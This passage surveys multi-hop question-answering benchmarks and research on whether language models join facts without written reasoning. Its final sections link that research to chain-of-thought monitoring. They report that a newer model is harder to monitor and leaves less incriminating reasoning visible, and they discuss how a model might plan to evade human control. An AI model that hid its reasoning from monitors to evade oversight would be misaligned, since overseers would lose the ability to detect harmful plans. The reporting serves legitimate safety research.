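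*Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that extracted a starting entity and a list of relations from each question, then used a reading model to look up one relation at a time. One version of the extractor could only copy relations from the question, so it could miss relations that the question implied but didn't name. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the racing driver Kerry Earnhardt, it produced "grandfather" twice instead of "father" twice. For a question about someone's mother-in-law, it extracted "mother" but used a placeholder for "spouse", because the question had no word for that relation.

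Both final answers were still right. The reading model returned Kerry's father, Dale Earnhardt, when asked for Kerry's grandfather, and then returned Dale's father when asked for a grandfather again. It probably chose the most plausible relative in the passages. In these two cases the passages let the model recover from a faulty plan, but recovery is harder when the missing words also determine what to search for.

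The boundary is somewhat blurred in the other types too. "Who is younger?" is easiest to answer from two dates of birth, which don't appear in the question. The copying version again used the word "younger" as its relation. But the comparison is in the wording, so these questions are much closer to the explicit end.

### What the evidence triples add

HotpotQA labels the sentences that support an answer, but a sentence can contain several facts, so a system may pick the right sentence and still misread it. Suppose the question is who the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was. One sentence might give his parents as John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish, and another might give the 5th Earl's parents as John Cecil, 4th Earl of Exeter, and Frances Manners. A system that marks both sentences gets full credit for its supporting facts, even if it confuses the three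 earls or follows the mother's side.

The evidence triples for this question would be (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl) and (5th Earl, father, 4th Earl). They specify the fact to take from each sentence, the bridge entity, and the direction of the relation. Ho and colleagues made producing such triples a separate task, alongside giving the answer and the supporting sentences. Researchers can also use the triples to label other data automatically. For example, *ConRAG* (2026) reads the starting entity, bridge entities and links of 6,785 questions directly from them.

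F1 scores on the test set show how much harder this third task was for the original baseline, a modified version of the 2018 HotpotQA model. The joint score combines all three tasks:

| | Answer | Supporting sentences | Evidence triples | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Ho and colleagues | 43.9 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 5.4 |
| System of Fu and colleagues | 72.3 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 59.0 |
| People | 82.3 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 66.7 |

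For many of its correct answers, the baseline could not state the underlying facts. But part of the difficulty comes from Wikidata's vocabulary. A system that writes "nationality" where Wikidata has "country of citizenship" loses credit for a correct step. Even people scored only 75.6 on the triples in a sample of 100 questions.

A low triple score can reflect the wrong label for a relation as well as bad reasoning, and Fu and colleagues' two versions show how much the labels can matter. The version in the table, which chose relations from a list of 35 Wikidata labels, scored 70.3 on evidence triples on the development set, while the version that copied words from the question scored 25.7. Their answer scores were almost the same, at 74.5 and 73.8. When seven graduate students rated the written chains from 1 to 5, the copied wording did slightly better, with 4.22 against 4.03, but the ratings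 varied too much for that difference to mean much.

### How many questions need both paragraphs?

Ho and colleagues say that their dataset "ensures that multi-hop reasoning is required". As evidence, they report that a single-hop model, one that isn't designed to combine paragraphs, scored an F1 of 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 8.7 points below its 64.6 on HotpotQA. They considered human performance on the two datasets comparable, which would mean that the new questions were harder for single-hop models without being harder in general. However, human performance is only loosely comparable, since the human F1 of 82.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA is nine points below HotpotQA's, although part of that gap may come from HotpotQA's more generous scoring of people.

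The claim also rests mainly on a minority of the questions. Before splitting the data, Ho and colleagues ran a single-hop model on all of it, with an F1 of 86.7. They put the 154,878 questions the model solved, about 80% of the total, into an easier training set. The remaining 37,728 became a hard training set, a development set and a test set of 12,576 questions each. A single-hop model should do badly on questions selected this way, so its lower score on them is weaker evidence for the question-generation method than it first appears. HotpotQA's test questions also went through a filter, but it removed a smaller share.

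A model can guess the answer to a multi-hop question, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the question needs only one hop. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 46% of the development set (5,791 questions), and most have only two possible answers. Guessing on these alone would add about 23 points to a model's overall score.

The checks on bridge questions ensure that the first paragraph alone isn't enough to answer them, but don't test whether the second alone is. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, and if only one of them says where somebody is buried, a reader can answer the question about *New World* without finding out who directed it. Min and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in HotpotQA.

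Later tests found that such shortcuts were common. *MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the dataset of the same name, trained models on samples of 20,000 questions from each dataset. A model that read one paragraph at a time scored 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64.8 on HotpotQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue.

Another of its models picked out the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question, with an F1 of 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 67.6 on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model could evidently recognize the gold paragraphs from the set of ten alone. A likely reason is that a film's summary names its director and the director's summary is also in the set, while the distractors have no such links to each other. A good score on supporting sentences is therefore weak evidence that a system understood the question if it was given the ten paragraphs.

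### Templates make the plan easy to recover

Generating questions from templates also limits their variety. Thousands differ only in the names, and some are worded awkwardly, such as a question about two films that begins "Which film has the director died later". Misra and colleagues counted 29 relations across all the compositional and inference questions, which mention 98,284 entities.

Because the questions follow so few patterns, a model can learn to infer the plan from the wording. Fu and colleagues' extractor identified the question type correctly every time and the relations 99.9% of the time. The version that copied words needed only 1,000 labelled examples to reach 99.7% on its own task. Misra and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 to turn each question into a starting entity and two relations. It got both relations right 99.2% of the time but copied the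 starting entity exactly in only 78% of cases. In most of the other cases, it dropped a middle name or an addition such as "(film)".

These models had trained on the dataset's own templates, but newer general-purpose models also do well. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave models a question and its paragraphs and asked them to break the question into all its steps and mark which steps depend on others. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered 98% of the correct steps on a sample of 498 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, and 86% on MuSiQue. A program matched the steps by similarity of wording, so the exact percentages depend on how strict the matching was.

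Working out what to look up is therefore a small part of this dataset's difficulty, and most errors must come from finding the facts or joining them. Misra and colleagues' results support this. They trained their model on the triples until it could reproduce about 96% of them, then had it answer the two-hop questions from memory. Its best score was 29.4 EM, despite nearly perfect plans. Retrieved passages can supply missing facts, which is one reason to expect search to help more here than on questions where the model doesn't know what to look for.

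### Results by type

The number of facts a question needs is a poor guide to how hard it is. On the development set, Fu and colleagues' main system had these answer scores:

| Type | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge-comparison | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| Comparison | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Compositional | 63.9 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 58.3 | 66.4 |

Bridge-comparison questions need four facts and had by far the best scores. Fu and colleagues attribute this to simple relations, such as a film's director and the director's date of birth, which make each lookup easy. Having two candidates also helps. A system can also get a date slightly wrong and still pick the right film, whereas a mistake in a chain usually carries through to the answer.

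Liu and colleagues scored the plan instead of the answer, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, did worst on bridge-comparison questions. It recovered 97.6% of the links between steps on comparison questions, 63.4% on compositional and inference questions together, and only 30.8% on bridge-comparison questions, where it had to keep two chains separate and join them at the end. It also reversed some links in questions about family relations. Qwen3-32B recovered 92.3% of the links over all types, so it must have recovered at least about 77% on bridge-comparison questions, even if it made no mistakes on the other types.

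Chained questions cause most of the errors in systems that search for their own passages. In *PRISM* (2025), which uses language models to select evidence, compositional and inference questions made up 54% of the development set but 84% of the answers that didn't match the key. In about a third of all mismatches, the system had found every gold passage, so better search could not have fixed them.

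To help with chains, *IndexRAG* (2026) works out connections between documents in advance and stores them as extra text to search. This raised scores by 5.7 points on compositional questions and 3.7 on inference questions. Scores rose less on comparison questions (1.4 points) and bridge-comparison questions (0.2), probably because a stored connection tends to cover only one of the two chains.

Reasoning models have little trouble with 2WikiMultihopQA when they are given the passages. Yadav and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and reviewed the reasoning by hand. On 2WikiMultihopQA, nearly all the answers were correct, and for most models about 80% of the written reasoning chains had exactly the right hops. The scores leave out some defective questions, because the researchers first removed a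 quarter of the outputs across the three datasets where the passages didn't contain the answer.

### Ambiguous answers and mismatched labels

The answers come from Wikidata but the passages come from Wikipedia, and the two sources can disagree. Ho and colleagues found such a mismatch in 8 of 100 questions they sampled. In these cases, a system that reads the passage correctly gives an answer that doesn't match the answer key.

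Other questions have more than one good answer. In *A2Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for these by having several search agents answer each question many times and collecting answers that differed from the key. Four language models judged whether the retrieved text supported each alternative. For the training data, Zhang and colleagues kept an alternative if at least three of the four models approved it, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of those decisions. Of 15,000 training questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, 7.2% had another supported answer. In the evaluation sets, the share was 8.6% for 2WikiMultihopQA, 11.1% for HotpotQA and 19.7% for MuSiQue.

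Many of the cases concern how precise an answer should be. One question asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın, an Ottoman sultan's consort, died. The answer key gives Constantinople, but the search results also support Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Another asks which country the mother of Prince Nikolaus Wilhelm of Nassau came from. The key gives Germany, although she was a princess of Württemberg, which only later became part of Germany.

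String matching also introduces errors. Fu and colleagues' system answered "French-born" when asked for the nationality of the director of *Top Floor Girl*, but the answer key has "French". Scoring removes punctuation, which turns the answer into "frenchborn". That shares no word with "French", so it scores zero on both EM and F1. Misra and colleagues describe a similar case in which "British" is marked wrong as a person's nationality because the key has "United Kingdom".

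The official scoring script now accepts listed aliases of the correct answer, and *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) follows this practice. Çırağan Palace is not an alias of Constantinople, however, so giving one when the key lists only the other would still count as wrong.

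## Bamboogle and answering without written steps

Bamboogle has only 125 questions, all written by hand, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA each have thousands of test questions, many with shortcuts. Press and colleagues released Bamboogle in 2022 along with the Self-Ask prompt, to study a failure in which a language model knows two facts but can't answer a question that joins them. The failure is most common when the model has to answer without writing out steps. Researchers have since studied this failure by teaching models invented facts and by examining their internal states.

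### Two-hop questions that resist a web search

One Bamboogle question asks for the top speed of the third fastest bird. To answer it, a system must identify the bird, which is the bridge entity, and then find its speed. The question is explicit because its wording gives both steps. According to *BeamAggR* (2024), every question in the set involves a chain through a bridge entity. A system therefore can't gain points by guessing between two named candidates, as it can in 2WikiMultihopQA.

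*ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the questions as hard for a search engine to answer directly, although Wikipedia contains the evidence. *OptiSet* (2026) adds that the search engine's summary is often wrong. But a question can have a wrong summary and still need only one search. For example, a page that ranks birds by speed probably lists the speeds too, so anyone who opened it could answer the bird question.

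The questions were also not on the web when Press and colleagues wrote them, according to *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023). They have been public for four years, so recent models may have been trained on them.

The small number of questions makes scores imprecise, because each question is worth 0.8 percentage points. For a system with an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin of error at 50% accuracy is

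$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{125}} \approx 0.088,$$

or about 9 points either way. At 80% accuracy it is still 7 points. On HotpotQA's development set of 7,405 questions, the margin at 50% is only about 1 point.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but often not enough to show which is better. Suppose one method answers 66 questions correctly and another answers 73, a gain of 5.6 points. If both are right on 57 questions, the first alone is right on 9 and the second alone on 16. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so a gain of this size on Bamboogle is weak evidence that the second method is better unless the gain also appears on other datasets.

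Repeated runs on Bamboogle average out randomness in a model's answers, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 125 questions. *Graph Elicitation for Guiding Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses four runs on Bamboogle and one on larger datasets. Larger benchmarks have a similar problem when researchers test only a sample. *ARBOR* uses 200 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on each at 50% accuracy.

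### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts or because it can't join them. To separate the two causes, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model knows both single facts but fails the question that joins them:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, joined question wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}.$$

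Suppose two models each answer 200 two-hop questions, as well as the two single questions behind each one. The counts are invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 100 | 150 |
| Joined question also right | 60 | 90 |
| Joined question wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Compositionality gap | 40% | 40% |

The larger model answers 50% more questions, but only because it knows more facts, and it is no better at combining them. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, and found that the gap between knowing facts and combining them persisted up to the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

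Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the gap in newer models. They showed each model ten examples of a task, such as book titles paired with the year the author was born, and then gave it a new title. On four tasks with 100 examples each, they found these gaps:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
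| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

The gap narrowed with model size up to a point, but it didn't shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The two reasoning models could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering, and both had smaller gaps than comparable models from the same company. OpenAI has published little about how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

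These figures also include tasks that are not factual questions. Two of the four tasks were to name the capital of the country where a park is located and to give an author's year of birth. The other two were to translate a word's antonym into Spanish and to add 100 to a number and then double it.

### Ruling out remembered answers

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without joining the two facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model might answer "Yoko Ono" because her name often appears near the song's title, without identifying John Lennon. Shortcuts like this can therefore produce a low compositionality gap.

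*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) introduced the SOCRATES dataset. The name stands for "shortcut-free latent reasoning", where "latent" means without written steps. The dataset leaves out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as cases that a model could guess from common answers.

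The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. An example of a year bridge is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain actor was born?" Both kinds of question have two hops, so a single average for two-hop reasoning would hide most of the difference.

Filtering of this kind can only be approximate, because it is very hard to search everything a model has read. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a fictional city. The experiment went as follows:

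1. For 450 of the chains, they trained models on both single facts and on the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The training included answers with and without written steps, so the models could learn how to join facts.
2. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, in separate training examples.
3. Balesni and colleagues then asked the joined questions for these 243 chains.

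Balesni and colleagues wrote each question and answer in 30 different ways, which helps a model learn the fact rather than the wording of one sentence. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance level. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a random city.

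Changing where the facts came from changed the result:

| Source of the two facts | Joined questions answered without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second a real fact from pretraining | About 20% |

For the last row, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, then asked who created that person's favorite language. No training text linked the person to the language's creator, so the model must have joined the two facts when it answered correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, which means it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it could probably recall both.

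Latent two-hop reasoning is therefore possible, even in a fairly small model. Balesni and colleagues' experiment with two invented facts would have suggested otherwise on its own. Success in the same-document setting is weaker evidence than the result with one real fact, because the model may also have learned a direct link from the first name to the final city.

### A bridge found too late

One proposed explanation is that the model identifies the bridge too late to use it. A language model passes the question through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), and each layer works on the output of the one below. Earlier research suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in a few neighboring layers. Suppose the link from "Imagine" to John Lennon is stored around layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Yoko Ono around layer 10. By the time the model has identified Lennon, it has already passed the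 layers that could link him to Ono.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found this order inside models. The lower layers tended to identify the bridge entity, and the upper layers then used it for the second hop. To test whether models failed because they identified the bridge entity too late, the researchers fed the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This let the model use the layers in between again, and it often produced the right answer.

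Timing can't fully explain the failures with invented facts, however. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%, but Balesni and colleagues found chance-level accuracy. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up. This should have fixed the order, but the model still failed.

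They suggest that the form of the bridge entity matters too. A model that learns that Russ's spouse is Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to start from "Hay" in a question. To answer a question that joins these facts, the model must use the internal state that leads to the answer "Hay" as the starting point for the second fact, but ordinary training does little to make that state resemble the one formed when "Hay" appears in the question.

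Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested both ideas by replacing the model's internal state at the bridge. The questions had the form "Who is the head of state of the country of citizenship of this person?" At the end of the phrase describing the country, Shi inserted the state that the model has after reading the country's name in a neutral sentence. Doing this in the early to middle layers raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the country. Inserting the same state in the late layers didn't help.

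Shi then taught models changed facts, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new citizenship, but when asked for the head of state, they often named the old country's or just answered "Japan". In the layers where the second hop uses the bridge, their internal state usually still resembled the old country more than the new one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for the original versions, which relied on facts they had already learned.

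Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective. If $h$ is the model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" this person, and $e$ is its state after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence, the term is

$$\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2},$$

measured at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge. Training makes this distance small, while a further term keeps the citizenship of other people unchanged. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62% and 71%, without any two-hop questions in the training data.

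This is good evidence that the second hop still works after fine-tuning and that the problem is how the model represents the bridge. But the method copies the model's existing representation of "Japan", so it needs an entity the model already knows. The result therefore doesn't directly explain the failure with Russ and Hay, where the bridge is also new.

Some correct answers don't seem to involve a bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared first. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear at all, even when the answer was correct. Across tasks, the visibility of the bridge was only weakly related to accuracy.

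The logit lens can miss information that isn't stored in a word-like form, so the model may have represented the director in a way the lens didn't detect. The model may also have associated films directly with years. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports another result that doesn't fit a strict sequence of lookups. In a substantial share of cases, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 before the bridge did, and this happened more often in longer chains. Hop-by-hop lookup is probably only one of the ways models answer these questions.

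### What training has to provide

Other researchers have trained small models from scratch so that they can control all of the training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, where "implicit" refers to latent reasoning. They generated facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on these facts and on questions that combined them, with answers. The model then had to answer new combinations in a single pass. They counted a task as learned if accuracy exceeded 80%.

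The smallest training sets that worked, among the sizes they tried, were:

| Hops | 250 names, 10 relations | 500 names, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,000 questions | 20,000 questions |
| Three | 20,000 questions | 200,000 questions |
| Four | 80,000 questions | 2,000,000 questions |

On the larger set, the number of questions grew about tenfold with each extra hop because there were more ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to combine two and 160,000 ways to combine four. Even when trained on half of the two million four-hop questions, the model scored only 6.3%. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000.

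They describe the growth as exponential, but base this on only three chain lengths. The share of all possible questions needed for training fell, however, from half for two hops to a quarter for three and an eighth for four. Training on the shorter chains first considerably reduced the amount of data needed.

Yao and colleagues found that the trained model looked up one bridge after another in successive layers. They also argue on theoretical grounds that such a model needs more layers as chains get longer, so more data alone may not be enough for very long chains.

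What a model has seen a fact used for matters as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on a large set of single facts, but used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. They then tested new pairs:

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success |
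| No | Yes | Success, after longer training |
| Yes | No | Failure |
| No | No | Failure |

The model knew all the single facts, which differed only in their role in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what the upper layers learn. When a question asks for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers are never trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity, so they can't do it when a two-hop question requires it.

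Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found something similar with text closer to ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models on them. After training on only the biographies, the models answered about 97% of single-fact questions but almost no two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

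Karmim and colleagues then added sentences that joined two facts, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture, the small GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who weren't in the later question-answering training. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, it answered 1–2% correctly in every version of the experiment.

Added sentences that named the friend gave only 2% accuracy when used alone, while those that left the name out gave 54%. Test questions also leave out the friend's name, so the second kind is closer to what the model has to do. With even the best mixture, three-hop accuracy was about 1%, which suggests the model hadn't learned a general way of joining facts.

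Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see entities in joined contexts during pretraining before it can reason about them in this way. This seems too strong as a general rule, because Balesni and colleagues' fictional programmers had never appeared in such a context and Llama 3 8B still answered some questions about them. But in Karmim and colleagues' data, the unexposed people had only other unexposed people as friends and enemies, so the second fact was unfamiliar in that role too.

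Zhang and colleagues' results could reconcile the two. A real programming language will have appeared in many sentences that refer to it indirectly, so a model has been trained to use facts about the language's creator as a second step. The fictional person supplies only the first fact, which can be new. This explanation is an inference across models of very different sizes, and the GPT-2 models in Karmim and colleagues' experiments had at most 774 million parameters.

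### Why writing the bridge down helps

Writing out the steps avoids several of these problems. When a model answering the Radiohead question writes "Thom Yorke", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, including the early ones that had already run when the model first worked out the name. The model also processes the name as it would in any other sentence, so a bridge that was only suitable as an answer can now be used as part of a question.

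The same applies to each further hop. A chain of four lookups no longer has to fit into one pass through the layers, because each written name starts a new pass. The model also needs less training on particular combinations of facts, because it can answer a series of single-fact questions of a kind it already handles. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine certain facts only when they wrote out the steps.

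Writing down the bridge entity, such as "Thom Yorke", also lets a model use it as a search query, and Self-Ask depends on this. A model that works out the bridge without writing it down might still answer from memory, but it can't use the bridge to retrieve a new passage.

Retrieved passages can also remove the need to recall either fact, but the model still has to join them, which can be hard without written steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with short prompts that gave three people's birth years and then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to join two of these sentences to answer a question about a person's birth year.

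Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, reached about 50% at best with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. By January 2026, a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, could follow two and three hops through tables in its prompt without a mistake, as long as the prompt repeated the problem and the tables.

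### Newer models can reason further in silence

Latent reasoning over remembered facts has also improved. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions of the kind "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7% on the same questions, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

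The bridges in these questions are mostly numbers, which makes the improvement more impressive because earlier models did badly on SOCRATES when the bridge was a year. The questions also combine facts that rarely appear together, so remembered answers are unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The figures for Gemini are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. Any response with visible reasoning counted as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

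Gemini and Opus 4 also had help from their prompts, which listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This gave the models more tokens to process before answering. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Models can apparently use the extra positions for calculation, even when the text in them is irrelevant to the answer.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Several prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's international airport is named, and the prompts differ in how they identify the city:

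| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% as each row adds something to work out. Subramani puts its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would answer others of the same length. Subramani also chose the table's prompts as instructive examples, though Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

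The improvement may come from a looped architecture, in which the model runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token. A bridge found in a late layer can then go through earlier layers, much as it did when Biran and colleagues moved it back by hand. When Zhang and colleagues had their small model run the same four layers twice, it succeeded on all four kinds of pairs. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a version of this design. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a smaller model that runs its middle layers three times for every token.

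The cause of Astra's improvement is still disputed. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that Astra's hidden computation isn't substantially deeper than GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that looping helps even at that depth, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. No one has published a comparison of Astra with and without the loops.

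These results matter to researchers who monitor models by reading their chains of thought. If a model has to write down its steps to carry out a complicated plan, a person or another model may notice when the plan is harmful. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who worked on the study with invented facts and is now at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, not the architecture. But he called this kind of monitoring a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy, with "no good substitute now".

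The AI researcher Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, though a model that does more work per token may need to write less. It is also unclear how much we can learn about dangerous behavior from trivia questions. A person who knew the facts could answer most of Subramani's questions in under two minutes, whereas planning to evade human control would probably take many more steps.

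However, the facts needed for such a plan might already be in the prompt, and Balesni and colleagues found that models combine facts in the prompt more easily than facts from memory. They therefore recommend more realistic tests, in which an agent attempts a harmful task while another model reads its reasoning.

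## StrategyQA and Fermi problems: questions that hide their steps

The wording of a Bamboogle question always shows which facts to join. In contrast, most of the 2,780 yes/no questions that Geva and colleagues collected as StrategyQA leave the steps unstated, as in "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Fermi problems require rough estimates of things nobody has counted, such as how many high fives the basketball player LeBron James has given. The solver has to choose the steps and also come up with some of the numbers.

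### Writing questions without seeing the evidence

HotpotQA's writers had both gold paragraphs in front of them. People who write this way tend to reuse the wording they have just read, which makes the evidence easy to find by matching words. Geva and colleagues avoided this by showing writers very little text. Their crowd workers followed a process with four stages:

1. A worker received the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "Silk", with a short description and a target answer, yes or no. The worker wrote a question about the topic that had this answer, and listed the facts behind it.
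2. Two groups of language models tried to answer the question. The program rejected it if at least four of the five models in one group were right, or if all three in the other group were.
3. Another worker, who could see the answer and the facts, wrote the decomposition. For each step, this worker also named a Wikipedia page likely to contain the answer.
4. Three workers separately searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. They marked steps that only combine earlier answers, such as comparisons, as operations.

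The three models were retrained after every thousand questions, so a writer who found a trick that fooled them couldn't use it for long. The models rejected 3,305 questions, more than half of those written. Workers later marked 55 of the remaining 2,835 as having a wrong answer, which left 2,780.

StrategyQA questions average fewer than ten words, compared with 13.7 in HotpotQA, so they contain few clues for a search engine. Their decompositions average 2.9 steps and draw on an average of 2.3 paragraphs. The topics vary widely. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common kind of strategy, reasoning about physical properties, accounted for only 13%.

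### Plans that work and plans that don't

"Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" has a four-step decomposition:

1. Find out which kind of battery a Prius has.
2. Find out what material that battery consists of.
3. Look up the melting point of the material.
4. Check whether a microwave can get that hot.

The plan comes from knowing that melting depends on an object's temperature and material. It also contains a chain like those in HotpotQA, because the kind of battery determines the material and the material determines the melting point. A search using the question's own words would probably find articles about the Prius and microwave ovens, but the melting point is more likely to be in an article about a metal.

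Even with this plan, two people could follow the same steps correctly and reach opposite answers. Toyota has used both nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion batteries in the Prius, and either kind contains several materials that melt at different temperatures. "A microwave" could also mean a kitchen appliance or an industrial furnace.

Workers had to name a Wikipedia page for each step. This rule was meant to prevent unanswerable steps, such as listing the items Aristotle used, because a worker who tried to name a page with that list would notice that there isn't one.

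Comparing dates settles the Aristotle question because the answer is no, but it can't establish a yes. Geva and colleagues give "Does Justin Bieber own a Zune?" as a question they wanted to keep out. Bieber was alive when Microsoft sold this music player, so only a record of his belongings would settle the matter.

A model can also produce a plan that looks sensible but answers the wrong question. Geva and colleagues trained BART, a 2019 language model, to write decompositions. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", it generated a plan to find the depth of the sea, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. The steps are coherent, but the sea's depth is irrelevant because lifeboats float. Comparing a limit with a requirement works for the Prius battery example, and the model had apparently learned this pattern without learning when it applies.

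People agreed much more often. When two workers each decomposed the same 50 questions, they followed the same line of reasoning on 44 and reached the same answer on all 50. However, workers normally saw the question writer's list of facts, which would have steered both toward the same plan.

### How sound the questions are

The researchers checked the dataset by hand in samples of 100:

| Check | Result |
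|---|---|
| The question is both multi-step and implicit | 81% |
| The question is implicit | 82% |
| The question is multi-step | 95.5% |
| An expert agrees with the listed answer | 94% |
| One worker's paragraphs are enough to answer the question | 79% |
| An expert answers correctly with access to Wikipedia | 87% |

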